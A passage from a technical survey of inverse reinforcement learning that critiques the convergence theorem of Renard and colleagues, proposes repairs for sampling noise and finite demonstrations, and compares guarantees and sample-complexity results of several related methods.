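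Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, two of the four authors, wrote about the subject again in 2026. They say one would "ideally" want a regret guarantee for algorithms that update the policy in small increments. They point to other algorithms that have one but don't cite the 2024 theorem. This is at most weak evidence that they doubt the theorem, since they may have had other reasons for leaving it out.

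### The sample count omits the number of states and actions

Suppose the learner averages B runs for each estimate. Renard and colleagues count 2BT/(1 − γ) environment samples, which covers B runs for Q and B runs for the feature expectation in each iteration. Counting the runs for Q at every state-action pair gives, for S states and A actions,

(SA + 1) · BT/(1 − γ).

With 100 states and 5 actions, this is about 250 times the published figure. At γ = 0.9, B = 1 and T = 10,000, the total rises from 200,000 to 50 million.

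The missing factor doesn't affect the power of ε, because S and A are fixed while ε shrinks. It does matter for comparing the algorithm with a method that states its dependence on S and A, or for judging whether the algorithm is practical for a particular problem. A grid with twice as many cells along each side has four times as many states, so each iteration takes four times as much computation, even if the number of iterations stays the same.

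### More iterations can't replace missing demonstrations

The theorem bounds suboptimality for the demonstrator's actual policy, but the algorithm has only N recordings of it. The bound does not depend on N, so the guaranteed accuracy would be the same with one recording as with a million.

The example again has one state and two actions, with γ = 0 and τ = 1. The demonstrator chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin. She is exactly soft-optimal for zero reward, so the realisability error is zero. Because γ = 0, truncation causes no error, and Q is just the reward, so the learner's estimates of Q contain no noise. According to the theorem, the demonstrator's expected suboptimality should therefore approach zero as T grows.

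Now suppose the observer has recorded a single choice, the first action. The recorded feature average is (1, 0), as if she always chose that action. In each iteration the learner chooses it less often than the recording suggests, so the reward player raises its weight and lowers the other one until the limit stops them at a gap of 1. The recovered reward predicts a 73/27 split, and under that reward the coin-tossing demonstrator has a suboptimality of

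½ ln(0.5/0.731) + ½ ln(0.5/0.269) = 0.12.

More iterations bring the average weights closer to the limit, but the suboptimality stays near 0.12. If the recording had shown the second action, the weights would be reversed and the suboptimality would be the same, so the theorem also fails on average over possible recordings. With two recordings, half the time the observer sees each action once and recovers the right answer, which halves the average suboptimality to 0.06.

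The learner's sampling errors largely cancel over many iterations, because the learner makes new runs each time. The error in the recorded average is the same in every iteration, and the weights adapt to it. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out this reuse of a fixed dataset in a related family of algorithms, and its bound has a separate term for the number of demonstrations. Using a fresh demonstration in every iteration would also solve the problem, since its error would be independent of the current weights, but the algorithm would then need as many demonstrations as iterations.

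The bound has a simple repair. Let σ_E be the demonstrator's true feature expectation and σ̂_E the recorded average. The true suboptimality under w and the one computed from the recordings differ by w · (σ̂_E − σ_E). An algorithm that comes close to minimising the recorded version therefore adds at most

(w̄ − w*) · (σ̂_E − σ_E) ≤ 2 × (largest error in any recorded feature average)

to the true suboptimality. The inequality uses the limit on the weights, since both w̄ and w* have absolute values that add up to at most one. This term already includes the effect of cutting off the recordings, and the rest of it shrinks only as the observer collects more demonstrations. In the coin-toss example each feature average is off by 0.5, so the term allows an error of up to 1, comfortably more than the actual 0.12.

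### Sampling noise affects the next policy

The remaining problem is in the argument that the policy keeps up with the reward. With exact values of Q, a round of soft policy iteration never lowers the value of the policy. Lemma B.3 extends this to sampled values. The estimates are unbiased, and the lemma treats their errors as independent of the next policy, so the error terms are zero in expectation.

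But the next policy is the softmax of those same estimates. If the runs that start with some action happen to go well, the learner overestimates that action and takes it more often. So the actions it takes most often are, on average, ones it has overestimated. This is the "winner's curse" seen in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

The lemma fails most clearly when the current policy is already soft-optimal for the current reward. An exact update would leave the policy unchanged, but a noisy update changes it. Because the soft-optimal policy is unique, any policy that behaves differently has a lower value, so the expected value falls, which contradicts the lemma.

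For example, suppose the soft-optimal policy takes the first of two actions 80% of the time, so the true gap between their Q-values is τ ln 4 = 1.39τ. If the estimated gap is equally likely to be too high or too low by τ, the next policy takes the first action either 92% or 60% of the time. It loses value in both cases, by an average of 0.080τ per choice. An older paper, *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, treats inexact values separately and keeps an explicit term for the error they introduce.

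This noise also distorts the recovered reward. The two policies in the example take the first action 76% of the time on average. If the demonstrator takes it 80% of the time, the reward player keeps raising the gap until the learner's average frequency also reaches 80%. The resulting reward reflects both the demonstrator's preferences and a correction for the noise in the learner's choices.

| Error in the estimated gap | Reward gap that matches 80/20 | Soft-optimal probability under that reward |
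|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39τ | 80% |
| ±0.5τ | 1.46τ | 81% |
| ±τ | 1.68τ | 84% |
| ±2τ | 2.45τ | 92% |

These figures assume the smallest possible reward steps and a temperature of at most 0.4, so that the limit on the weights doesn't interfere. With errors of ±τ, the demonstrator's suboptimality under the recovered reward settles at 0.007τ per choice. More iterations with the same batch size don't reduce it.

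The algorithm's own estimates can easily have errors this large. In this example, if both actions lead back to the same state and γ = 0.9, the gap estimated from one run per action has a standard deviation of about 12.5τ when the algorithm is near the right answer. Reducing that to τ takes about 157 runs per action.

Larger batches shrink the bias, and one can derive how quickly. If the estimates of Q in a state are off by at most M, choosing from them costs at most M²/(2τ), which follows from the single-choice identity and the curvature of the smoothed maximum. If one run has variance at most v, then averaging B runs makes the expected squared error of each estimate at most v/B. The expected cost in the worst state is therefore at most SAv/(2τB). This cost can recur at every later step of the new policy, which multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ), and the recursion for the lag multiplies it by 1/(1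 − γ) again. Noise thus adds at most

SAv / ( 2τB(1 − γ)² )

to the average lag. The rest of the proof goes through as before, because the learner's feature estimates come from fresh runs that are independent of the current weights.

The repaired bound on the expected suboptimality is the sum of the realisability error, O(1/√T) for T iterations, O(1/B) for B runs per estimate, and the error from the demonstrations. Reducing the two middle terms to ε takes about 1/ε² iterations with about 1/ε runs per estimate, so for a fixed problem the learner needs O(1/ε³) environment samples instead of O(1/ε²). Reaching a total variation distance of ε, apart from the error due to the demonstrations, takes O(1/ε⁶) samples instead of O(1/ε⁴).

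These rates are upper bounds from a simple argument, and a better algorithm or a finer analysis may improve on them. Lan (2021) proved in *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* that, for a fixed reward, noisy policy updates can reach accuracy ε with O(1/ε) samples when the regulariser is strongly convex, as negative entropy is. Such methods can keep part of the old policy at each update, as the algorithm in Renard's thesis can, so errors from different iterations partly cancel. Using such an update to restore the 1/ε² rate would require proving that the policy still keeps up with the changing reward.

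## What do other convergence results for unknown dynamics guarantee?

Several other methods learn from demonstrations without knowing the transition law, and most have a convergence theorem. These theorems give similar-looking rates for different quantities, some of which give little information about the reward.

### Four quantities that can converge

- **The gradient norm.** If the gradient of the fitting objective shrinks to zero, the reward parameters approach a stationary point, where no small change improves the fit to first order.
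- **The value of the learner's policy.** The learner ends up earning nearly as much as the demonstrator under every reward in some class, so it does well whichever of them is the true one.
- **The demonstrator's suboptimality under the learned reward.** Renard and colleagues bound this quantity.
- **The reward itself.** The learned reward approaches the true one, which is possible only after some rule has picked one member of the equivalence class.

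Convergence of the reward is the most informative guarantee. If the learned reward is within e of the true reward at every state-action pair, a demonstrator who is optimal for the true reward is at most 2e/(1 − γ) suboptimal under the learned one. The converse fails because potential shaping can change the reward without changing which policies are optimal, so a demonstrator can be optimal under a learned reward that is far from the true one. Behavioural cloning can produce a good policy without learning a reward at all.

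If the reward is a nonlinear function of its parameters, the gradient can be small even when the reward fits the demonstrations poorly. Consider again the demonstrator with one state who chooses the first of two actions 80% of the time, with γ = 0 and τ = 1. Suppose the first action's reward is 3 tanh θ and the second's is zero, where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. This reward fits her exactly at θ = 0.5. At θ = −5, the first action's reward is almost −3, so the predicted probability that she chooses it is only 5%. Yet the gradient of the log-likelihood there is only 0.0004, because tanh is nearly flat at that point. If the reward were θ instead of 3 tanh θ, a gradient that small would put the predicted probability within 0.04 percentage points of 80%.

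### Nonlinear rewards and stationary points

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, allow any reward r(s, a; θ) that varies smoothly with its parameters θ, such as a smooth neural network. They maximise the discounted log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions,

L(θ) = E[ Σₕ γʰ log π_θ(aₕ|sₕ) ],

where π_θ is the soft-optimal policy for θ at τ = 1. Each iteration has three steps:

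1. Update the policy π_k to π_{k+1} by one round of soft policy iteration under the current reward.
2. Draw one demonstration, run π_{k+1} once, and add up γʰ ∇_θ r(sₕ, aₕ; θ) along each of the two trajectories.
3. Move θ by a step size α times the demonstration's sum minus the learner's sum.

For a linear reward, ∇_θ r is the feature vector, so this method is close to the algorithm of Renard and colleagues. But here the learner runs the new policy instead of the old one, which removes the one-step lag seen in the earlier worked example, and the parameters are unbounded.

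The theorem assumes that the reward's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly with θ. It also assumes that every policy keeps returning to every state and settles quickly into stable long-run frequencies. The driver's trip violates this second assumption, because she never leaves the office once she arrives. The proof also assumes that the soft Q-values in step 1 are exact.

Under these assumptions, if the step size for a run of K iterations is proportional to 1/√K, the largest error in log π_{k+1} relative to the soft-optimal policy for the current reward and the squared gradient norm both fall as 1/√K when averaged over the run. With a step size of K^(−σ), the average squared gradient norm is of order K^(−σ) + K^(−(1−σ)), and this bound falls fastest when σ = ½, where the two terms are equal.

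Zeng and colleagues summarise this as O(1/ε²) updates, where ε is the squared norm. Bringing the norm itself down to ε therefore takes O(1/ε⁴). These are numbers of updates, not environment samples. A learner that estimated Q from runs would have the same noise in its next policy that affects Renard and colleagues' proof, and this theorem doesn't account for that noise.

If the reward is linear, L is concave, so every stationary point is a global maximum. Zeng and colleagues prove this by showing that their problem is the dual of maximising causal entropy subject to matching features. Concavity also means that the shortfall in L is at most the gradient norm times the distance to the best weights. At τ = 1, this shortfall equals the demonstrator's suboptimality minus the realisability error. If the distance to the best weights stays bounded, the gradient bound implies that the average shortfall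 falls as K^(−1/4), so reaching ε takes about 1/ε⁴ updates. Renard and colleagues' method needs only 1/ε² updates when Q is exact, because their argument uses convexity from the start.

Zeng and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with one demonstration per robot. They tried a reward that depends only on the state and one that also depends on the action. The main comparison method, f-IRL, learns a state-only reward by matching how often the demonstrator visits each state. Scores are total rewards averaged over six random seeds.

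| Robot | Cloning | f-IRL | New method, state-only | New method, state-action | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

Cloning fails with so little data, though unlike the other methods it could not train in the simulator. The better of the two new versions beats f-IRL by 9% on Ant but by only 1% to 3% on the other robots. These scores measure the performance of the learner's policy, which the theorem does not bound for a neural network.

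Another test bears more directly on the reward. The researchers learned a reward from a normal Ant and used it to train a disabled one. The disabled Ant scored 188 with this reward, 156 with the f-IRL reward and 320 with the true reward. It scored −1 with the reward from IQ-Learn, a 2021 method that learns soft Q-values and derives the reward from them.

### Average reward instead of a discount factor

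The methods so far need the demonstrator's discount factor, which her choices alone don't reveal. Wu, Ke and Wu avoid this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion* (NeurIPS 2023) by assuming that she maximises her long-run average reward per step, including the entropy bonus. This suits tasks that go on indefinitely, like walking or maintaining buses, but not the driver's single trip, where both routes end in the office and have a long-run average reward of zero.

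Without discounting, the total future reward is usually infinite. The Q-value therefore adds up how far each step's reward lies above or below the policy's average ρ(π):

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₕ ( r(sₕ, aₕ) + ℋ(π(·|sₕ)) − ρ(π) ) ], starting from (s, a).

The algorithm, inverse policy mirror descent, also makes one policy update per reward update. With policy step size η, the mirror-descent step for entropy works out as

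π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s)^(1/(1+η)) · exp( η Q(s, a)/(1+η) ).

This has the same form as the update in Renard's thesis. The reward parameters are then adjusted to reduce the difference between the demonstrator's average reward and the learner's.

Wu and colleagues have no discounting to shrink old errors in Q, so they assume instead that each update shrinks the span of the error (its largest value minus its smallest) by some factor κ below one. This holds, for example, if any two state-action pairs have some chance of leading to the same next state. A weaker assumption, that the span shrinks only after several steps, is also enough. As in the 2022 theorem, every policy must also settle into stable long-run frequencies.

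The average squared gradient norm then falls as 1/√K, but only down to a floor proportional to

ν √(SA) / (1 − κ),

where ν bounds the typical error of the Q-estimates. More iterations don't lower this floor, so the advertised O(1/ε²) rate applies only to values of ε above it. The floor also grows with the number of states and actions. Still, this theorem does account for errors in Q, which the 2022 theorem assumes away.

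In MuJoCo tests over five runs, the method beat f-IRL on four of the five robots. The largest gain was on Humanoid, where it scored 7,379, compared with 3,580 for f-IRL and 7,137 for the demonstrator. On Ant, it scored 4,053 to f-IRL's 5,460. Wu and colleagues suggest that Ant's legs make it slow to get from one arbitrary state to another, which would make the contraction assumption less likely to hold. The scores aren't comparable with those in the table above, because their Half-Cheetah demonstrator scored 15,467, compared with 5,098 in the table.

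They also compared learned rewards with true ones on two smaller control tasks, using state-action pairs from four episodes. Their learned rewards had smaller errors than IQ-Learn's, even though IQ-Learn had the demonstrator's correct discount factor of 0.99. The theorem doesn't imply this result, because a stationary point can be far from the true reward.

### Games without entropy

The game between a policy player and a reward player predates its regularised form. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) describes a version that Syed and Schapire published in 2007. The feature weights are non-negative and sum to one. After each round, the reward player raises the weights of features on which the demonstrator outscored the learner. It multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the gap in scores, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The policy player responds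 with an optimal policy for the new weights. At the end, the learner picks one of its policies at random and follows it.

With d features, this method takes O(log(d)/ε²) rounds to come within ε of the demonstrator's value, while Abbeel and Ng's method needs O((d/ε²) log(d/ε)). For 1,000 features, log d is only 6.9. However, both methods solve a complete planning problem in every round, which requires the transition law.

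The guarantee is about the learner's policy. The regret argument from the previous section shows that the average weights also nearly minimise the demonstrator's suboptimality. But without entropy, the reward may still assign the same value to what she did and what she avoided.

Shani and colleagues removed the need for a known transition law. Their learner has weaker access to the environment than a generative model would give, because it starts every episode from the usual starting point and has to explore. To encourage exploration, the algorithm treats rarely tried actions as better than its data suggest, and reduces this bonus as the data accumulate. The learner and the reward player each make one small update per episode. For finitely many states and actions and any bounded reward, the learner's total shortfall over K episodes, including those early in learning, is O(√K) plus an error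 proportional to K that depends on the number of demonstrations. The bound on the average shortfall therefore falls as 1/√K towards a limit set by the demonstrations.

Tables of states and actions become impractical in large environments. Luca Viano and co-authors studied interactive learning with features instead in *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (2022) and *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions* (2024). According to *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025), this line of work still needs to run trajectories in the environment and adds assumptions about the environment's structure.

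### Fixed data and an estimated environment

In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) study a learner that has only recordings and no simulator. They estimate the transition law from recorded transitions, which need not come from the demonstrator, then run a version of the 2022 algorithm inside this estimated environment, or "world model". The model is unreliable where data are scarce, so they add a penalty to the reward of any state-action pair whose transitions are uncertain. This keeps the learner's policy away from places where the model might be badly wrong.

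The estimated environment introduces an error into the likelihood, because the demonstrator acted in the real environment and the learner plans in the estimated one. Zeng and colleagues bound this error by a constant times γ/(1 − γ) times the average distance between the true and estimated transition probabilities. The average weights each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator visits it, so errors at pairs she never visits don't add to the bound.

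Covering only the pairs the demonstrator visits may save little data. A soft-optimal demonstrator takes every action with some probability, so these pairs include every pair reachable from the starting states. The theorem also requires the same number of transitions from each of them, however rare. For 100 states and 5 actions, the total number of transitions grows as 50,000/ε², ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

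With that much data, the reward that maximises the approximate likelihood has a true likelihood within ε of the maximum. Both likelihoods use policies that are optimal in the estimated, penalised environment. The demonstrator's true reward need not maximise the true likelihood, because its optimal policy in that environment can differ from how she acted in the real one. As before, the algorithm is guaranteed to reach a stationary point for nonlinear rewards and an approximate global optimum for linear ones.

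### Known rewards for anchor actions

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, avoid estimating the transition law. They rely instead on the economists' assumption that the observer knows the reward of one anchor action a* in every state. This fixes the level of the Q-values through the anchor's Bellman equation,

Q(s, a*) = r(s, a*) + γ E[V(s′)].

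The GLADIUS algorithm fits Q by minimising two terms together: the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions, as in behavioural cloning, and the squared error in the anchor's Bellman equation. The second term is hard to estimate because each recorded transition shows one next state, not the average over next states. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, and γ = 0.9. Even if Q is exactly right, the squared error computed from single transitions averages 0.81 × 25 = 20.25. Minimising this error would distort Q by making the values of the next states more similar.

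GLADIUS corrects this with a second function, ζ(s, a), which it trains by regression to predict V(s′). The Bellman term becomes

( r(s, a*) + γV(s′) − Q(s, a*) )² − γ² ( V(s′) − ζ(s, a*) )².

When ζ is accurate, the subtracted part averages exactly 20.25 in the example. The algorithm then computes the reward of any action as Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a), so ζ replaces the transition law with a single average for each state-action pair.

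Kang and colleagues prove more than approach to a stationary point. They show that their objective g satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires some c > 0 with

½ ‖∇g(θ)‖² ≥ c ( g(θ) − min g ).

A small gradient then implies a nearly optimal fit, even if g isn't convex. In the tanh example, c would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the condition to hold at θ = −5, so the condition would be useless there. Under the theorem's assumptions, the error in Q, averaged over the pairs the demonstrator visits, falls at best as T^(−1/4) in the number of gradient steps T and as N^(−1/2) in the number of recorded transitions N.

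These assumptions are restrictive. The function class must contain the true Q, and the function must be able to change its value independently at each sampled state-action pair, which takes at least as many parameters as there are such pairs. If the states are continuous and each appears only once in the data, a function this flexible can give every recorded action a probability close to one. The fit then keeps improving as the Q-values move further apart, so no finite best fit exists, although the theorem assumes one. The proof therefore seems more reliable for data that revisit the same states many times than for the continuous states it is meant to cover.

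The experiments use a simulated version of Rust's bus problem, in which maintenance costs 1 per unit of mileage and a new engine costs 5. With 1,000 recordings of 100 periods each, GLADIUS estimated the rewards with an average error of 0.52%. Rust's method had an error of 0.71%, even though it was given the true transition law and the correct form of the cost function. Cloning had an error of 72% and IQ-Learn 113%. With 100 irrelevant variables added to the state, the error of GLADIUS rose only to about 11%.

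The comparison with Rust's method depends on the mileage at which one measures the error. Most of the data come from buses with low mileage, so the error measure mostly reflects accuracy at low mileage. At a mileage of 10, which does not occur in the data, GLADIUS estimates the maintenance reward as −9.36 and Rust's method estimates it as −10.12, while the true value is −10.

### Classification followed by regression

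*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises the anchor. A 2026 revision names the method GenPQR. The observer picks a reference distribution μ over actions in each state and fixes the average reward under it:

Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s).

If μ puts all its weight on one action, this is an anchor. If μ is uniform and g is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero.

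The method starts from the reward that always fits, log π_E(a|s), and finds the shaping term that makes it satisfy this condition. A classifier first estimates log π_E from the recorded actions. Regression then solves

Q(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[ Σ_b μ(b|s′) Q(s′, b) ].

This is ordinary evaluation of the fixed policy μ, so the equation is linear and involves no search for an optimal policy. The reward is

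r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) Q(s, b) + g(s).

This reward is a shaped version of log π_E. Let V(s) = −Σ_b μ(b|s) Q(s, b). Substituting the equation for Q into the reward gives log π_E(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)], which is the inversion formula at τ = 1. Averaging the reward under μ gives g(s), as required.

Here the reward itself converges. With n recorded transitions, its typical error on the demonstrator's data is of order 1/√n, plus an error for whatever the regression functions can't represent. The constants depend on how well her data cover the actions in μ, and the classifier's part of the error scales as 1/√p, where p is the probability of her rarest action. If she takes that action 1% of the time, this factor is 10.

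The method also pools information from all actions. In simulations with 40 actions, where the anchor action was rare, its mean squared error stayed below 0.5. DeepPQR, an earlier method that uses only transitions from the anchor action, had an error above 4.

All of this assumes that the normalisation is right. The driver has only one available action in a jam or on the side streets, so anchoring every state requires knowing both penalties in advance. If an observer sets them to zero, along with the reward for choosing the ring road, then at τ = 0.106 the driver's 80/20 split gives a reward of 0.147 for choosing the side streets and zero for everything else. This reward fits her choices perfectly, but under it she would still take the side streets on 80% of mornings after the city widened the ring road.

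Sometimes data can supply the normalisation. If a second dataset records states and the rewards people received there, but not their actions, the average reward in each state gives g for μ = π_E. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* reports a mean squared error of 0.21 in a simulation with 20 actions and 5,000 of these extra records, compared with 0.44 for the same method with a correct anchor and no extra data.

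### Imitation from state-action pairs alone

Moulin and colleagues use even less data. Their algorithm, SPOIL, sees the demonstrator's states and actions but not the transitions between them, and it returns a policy without a reward. It relies on an identity for the value gap between the demonstrator and a learner with policy π:

(1 − γ) [ J(r, π_E) − J(r, π) ] = E[ Q^π(s, a) − Σ_b π(b|s) Q^π(s, b) ],

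where the expectation is over the demonstrator's state-action pairs and Q^π is the learner's Q-function under the true reward. The recordings supply everything on the right except Q^π, which depends on both the unknown reward and the unknown transition law.

SPOIL is therefore set up as a two-player game over Q-functions. In each round, one player picks the Q from a given class that makes the gap look largest, and the policy player multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ(s, a)) and rescales. If the class contains Q^π for every policy π, a policy that makes the worst-case gap small also makes the true gap small. Getting the gap below ε takes about 1/ε² recorded pairs if Q is linear in known features, and about 1/ε⁴ in general.

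The demonstrator can follow any policy, even an irrational one, but the assumption on the class is strong because it must hold for every policy, not just the demonstrator's. In a simulated environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only 7 features, SPOIL imitated both a simple demonstrator and a neural network, while cloning did much worse on the neural network. Moulin and colleagues point out that cloning should do better in the opposite case, when the demonstrator is simpler than the environment.

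### The guarantees compared

In the table, K and T count iterations or episodes, and n counts recorded transitions or state-action pairs.

| Work | Access to the environment | Reward class | What converges | Rate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renard and colleagues | Generative model | Linear | Demonstrator's suboptimality | 1/√T, plus errors from sampling and demonstrations | Bounded weights |
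| Zeng and colleagues, 2022 | Runs, with exact Q-values | Smooth, can be nonlinear | Squared gradient norm | 1/√K | Every policy settles quickly |
| Wu and colleagues | Runs, with estimated Q-values | Smooth, can be nonlinear | Squared gradient norm | 1/√K, down to a floor | Updates shrink the span of errors |
| Syed and Schapire | Known transition law | Linear | Learner's value | √(log(d)/T) | Exact planning in every round |
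| Shani and colleagues | Ordinary interaction | Any bounded table | Learner's average value during learning | 1/√K, plus an error from demonstrations | Finitely many states and actions |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2023 | Recorded transitions | Smooth, can be nonlinear | Likelihood, using the estimated environment | 1/√n for the best fit | Data cover all pairs the demonstrator visits |
| Kang and colleagues | Recorded transitions | Can be nonlinear | Q-values, and through them the reward | T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2) | Known anchor rewards, very flexible functions |
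| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* | Recorded transitions | Can be nonlinear | Normalised reward | 1/√n, plus approximation error | Correct normalisation, no very rare actions |
| Moulin and colleagues | Recorded state-action pairs | No explicit reward | Learner's value | n^(−1/2) if linear, n^(−1/4) in general | Class contains every policy's Q-function |

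## How many demonstrations are needed?

A learned reward can be wrong because the algorithm stopped too early or because the recordings misrepresent the demonstrator. Let w* be the weights that fit the demonstrator best, ŵ the weights that fit her N recordings best, and w̄ the weights that the algorithm returns. Her suboptimality under w̄ then splits into three parts:

Δ(w̄) = Δ(w*) + [ Δ(ŵ) − Δ(w*) ] + [ Δ(w̄) − Δ(ŵ) ].

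Δ(w*) is the realisability error, which only a different reward class can reduce. The middle bracket is the statistical error, which only more demonstrations can reduce. The last bracket is the optimisation error, which shrinks with more iterations and simulation. The bound of Renard and colleagues has no statistical term, so it failed for the coin-tossing demonstrator with a single recording.

### Demonstrations that grow as 1/ε²

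Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gave a guarantee in 2024 that counts the two kinds of effort separately. Their algorithm works like that of Renard and colleagues, but with a double loop. The rewards are tables whose absolute values add up to at most one, and values carry the factor 1 − γ, so they lie between −1 and 1 before the entropy bonus. For one demonstrator, S states and A actions, their Theorem 4.1 makes her at most ε-suboptimal under the averaged reward, with probability at least 1 − δ, given on the order of

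- log(SA/δ)/ε² demonstrations, each about log(1/ε)/log(1/γ) steps long,
- 1/ε² iterations, with a planning error of at most about ε in each,
- log(SA/(δε))/ε² fresh runs of the learner's policy per iteration.

The total number of simulated runs therefore grows as 1/ε⁴, but the number of demonstrations grows only as 1/ε². The theorem also covers K demonstrators who share a reward and act in different environments, in which case each must supply about K times as many demonstrations.

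The number of demonstrations needed follows from the repair used earlier for Renard and colleagues' theorem. Replacing the true occupancy measure with the recorded one adds an error of at most twice the largest error in any entry. Each entry is an average of N independent numbers between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, guarantees that every entry's error is below ε/2 with probability at least 1 − δ once N reaches 2 log(2SA/δ)/ε². With 500 state-action pairs, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 198,000 demonstrations. Having a thousand times as many pairs would raise that number by only 70%, but halving ε would quadruple it.

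This count is usually higher than necessary, because it assumes that suboptimality rises in proportion to the error in the recorded averages. For example, the demonstrator with one state and τ = 0.5 chooses the first of two actions 80% of the time. In 100 recorded choices, her recorded frequency is typically off by 0.04, so the bound on the statistical error is about 0.08, but the actual error averages about 0.0025. The actual error is smaller because the loss is flat at its minimum, so a small mistake in the weights raises the loss in proportion to the square of the mistake. With 10,000 choices, the bound falls tenfold to 0.008, while the actual error falls a hundredfold to 0.000025.

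### Fitting a reward and fitting a likelihood

In 2026 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turned this observation into a theorem for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. States and actions may be continuous. They build on the link between the min-max loss and maximum likelihood described earlier, which for one recording becomes

−τ Σₕ log π(aₕ|sₕ) = [ J*(r) − Σₕ r(sₕ, aₕ) ] + luck.

Here J*(r) is the soft-optimal value averaged over starting states, the bracket is the min-max loss, and the luck now includes how good a starting state she drew. Luck averages to zero because she chooses each action before she knows where it will lead. The two losses therefore have the same minimisers at the population level (averaged over infinitely many recordings). For this to hold on finite data, the luck itself has to be zero, as it is when the starting state and the transitions are deterministic.

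### Errors that fall as 1/N

The main theorem assumes linear rewards with bounded features and weights. It depends on the curvature of the min-max loss, meaning how fast its slope changes as the weights move. The demonstrator's recorded features enter the loss only through a term that is linear in w, so the curvature comes entirely from J* and is the same for the recorded loss and the population loss. At w* it is the matrix

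C = (1/τ) Σₕ E[ gₕ gₕᵀ ],

where gₕ is the feature advantage of the chosen action: how much more of each feature that action leads to than the policy's average action in the same state. The expectation follows the soft-optimal policy for w*. The curvature condition requires C to be positive in every direction, with a smallest eigenvalue λ > 0. In other words, any change of weights must change some choice that the policy actually faces.

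The 1/N rate comes from a short calculation. The recorded loss equals the population loss minus w · (σ̂_E − σ_E), where σ̂_E − σ_E is the error in the demonstrator's recorded feature expectation. Near the minimum, this tilt moves the best weights by about

ŵ − w* ≈ C⁻¹ (σ̂_E − σ_E).

The recorded averages are off by an amount of order 1/√N, and so are the weights. The extra loss is about half of (ŵ − w*)ᵀ C (ŵ − w*), which is of order 1/N. If Σ_E is the covariance of her feature totals from one recording to the next, classical statistics gives an average squared weight error, measured with C, of d*/N and an average extra loss of d*/(2N), where

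d* = trace( Σ_E C⁻¹ )

is the effective dimension. Classical theory proves this only as N goes to infinity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved it for finite N, up to constants, by showing that C changes by at most a factor of e within a certain distance of w*. With probability at least 1 − δ, and once N is large enough,

(ŵ − w*)ᵀ C (ŵ − w*) ≲ d* log(1/δ)/N + B² log²(1/δ)/(λN²),

where B bounds the length of the feature totals and ≲ hides a constant. The KL divergence between her distribution over whole trajectories and the learned one exceeds the smallest value in the class by at most about 1/τ times the same amount. The theorem doesn't require the class to contain a reward that fits her.

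When the squared error in the weights shrinks as 1/N, the error itself shrinks as 1/√N. In the 80/20 example, the typical error in the reward gap is 0.125 after 100 choices and 0.0125 after 10,000, compared with a true gap of 0.69. The 2026 theorem instead reduces the number of demonstrations needed to match her behaviour. With the 2024 guarantee and Pinsker's inequality, reaching a total variation distance of ε between policies takes about 1/ε⁴ demonstrations. Under the 2026 theorem, about 1/ε² are enough if the class contains her reward.

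With the constants in the proof and 95% confidence, the theorem applies to the 80/20 example only after about 1,850 recorded choices. If the demonstrator takes the second action only 1% of the time, the minimum rises to about 30,000, because the curvature is sixteen times smaller. The number needed must depend somewhat on how rare the action is. At the 1% rate, there is a 37% chance that the action never appears in 100 choices, and then only the limit on the weights keeps the estimate finite. Another version of the theorem has no minimum N, but it multiplies the error by a factor that grows with the size of the weights and with 1/τ.

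### Effective dimension and random outcomes

If transitions are deterministic and the reward class contains the demonstrator's reward, the effective dimension is τ times the number of weights, d. With N demonstrations, the average KL divergence for a whole trajectory is then about d/(2N), regardless of the trajectory's length. For the 22 features of the Pittsburgh taxi study and 1,000 recorded trips, this would be 0.011. Pinsker's inequality then limits the error in the probability of any event on the trip to about 7 percentage points.

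When transitions are random, the effective dimension also includes the variance that chance adds to the demonstrator's feature totals. Suppose she buys a raffle ticket 80% of the time, each ticket wins 10 tokens with probability 0.1, and the only feature is the number of tokens won. Her choices contribute 0.16 to the variance in her winnings, and the draw contributes 7.2. The effective dimension is therefore 46τ instead of τ, so the min-max method needs 46 times as many recordings as it would if every ticket gave exactly one token.

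Maximum likelihood avoids this problem because it counts purchases and ignores winnings. After 100 recordings, the purchase frequency is typically off by 0.04 and the average winnings by 0.27. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, in general, the likelihood method has effective dimension d when the class contains her reward, whether or not transitions are random.

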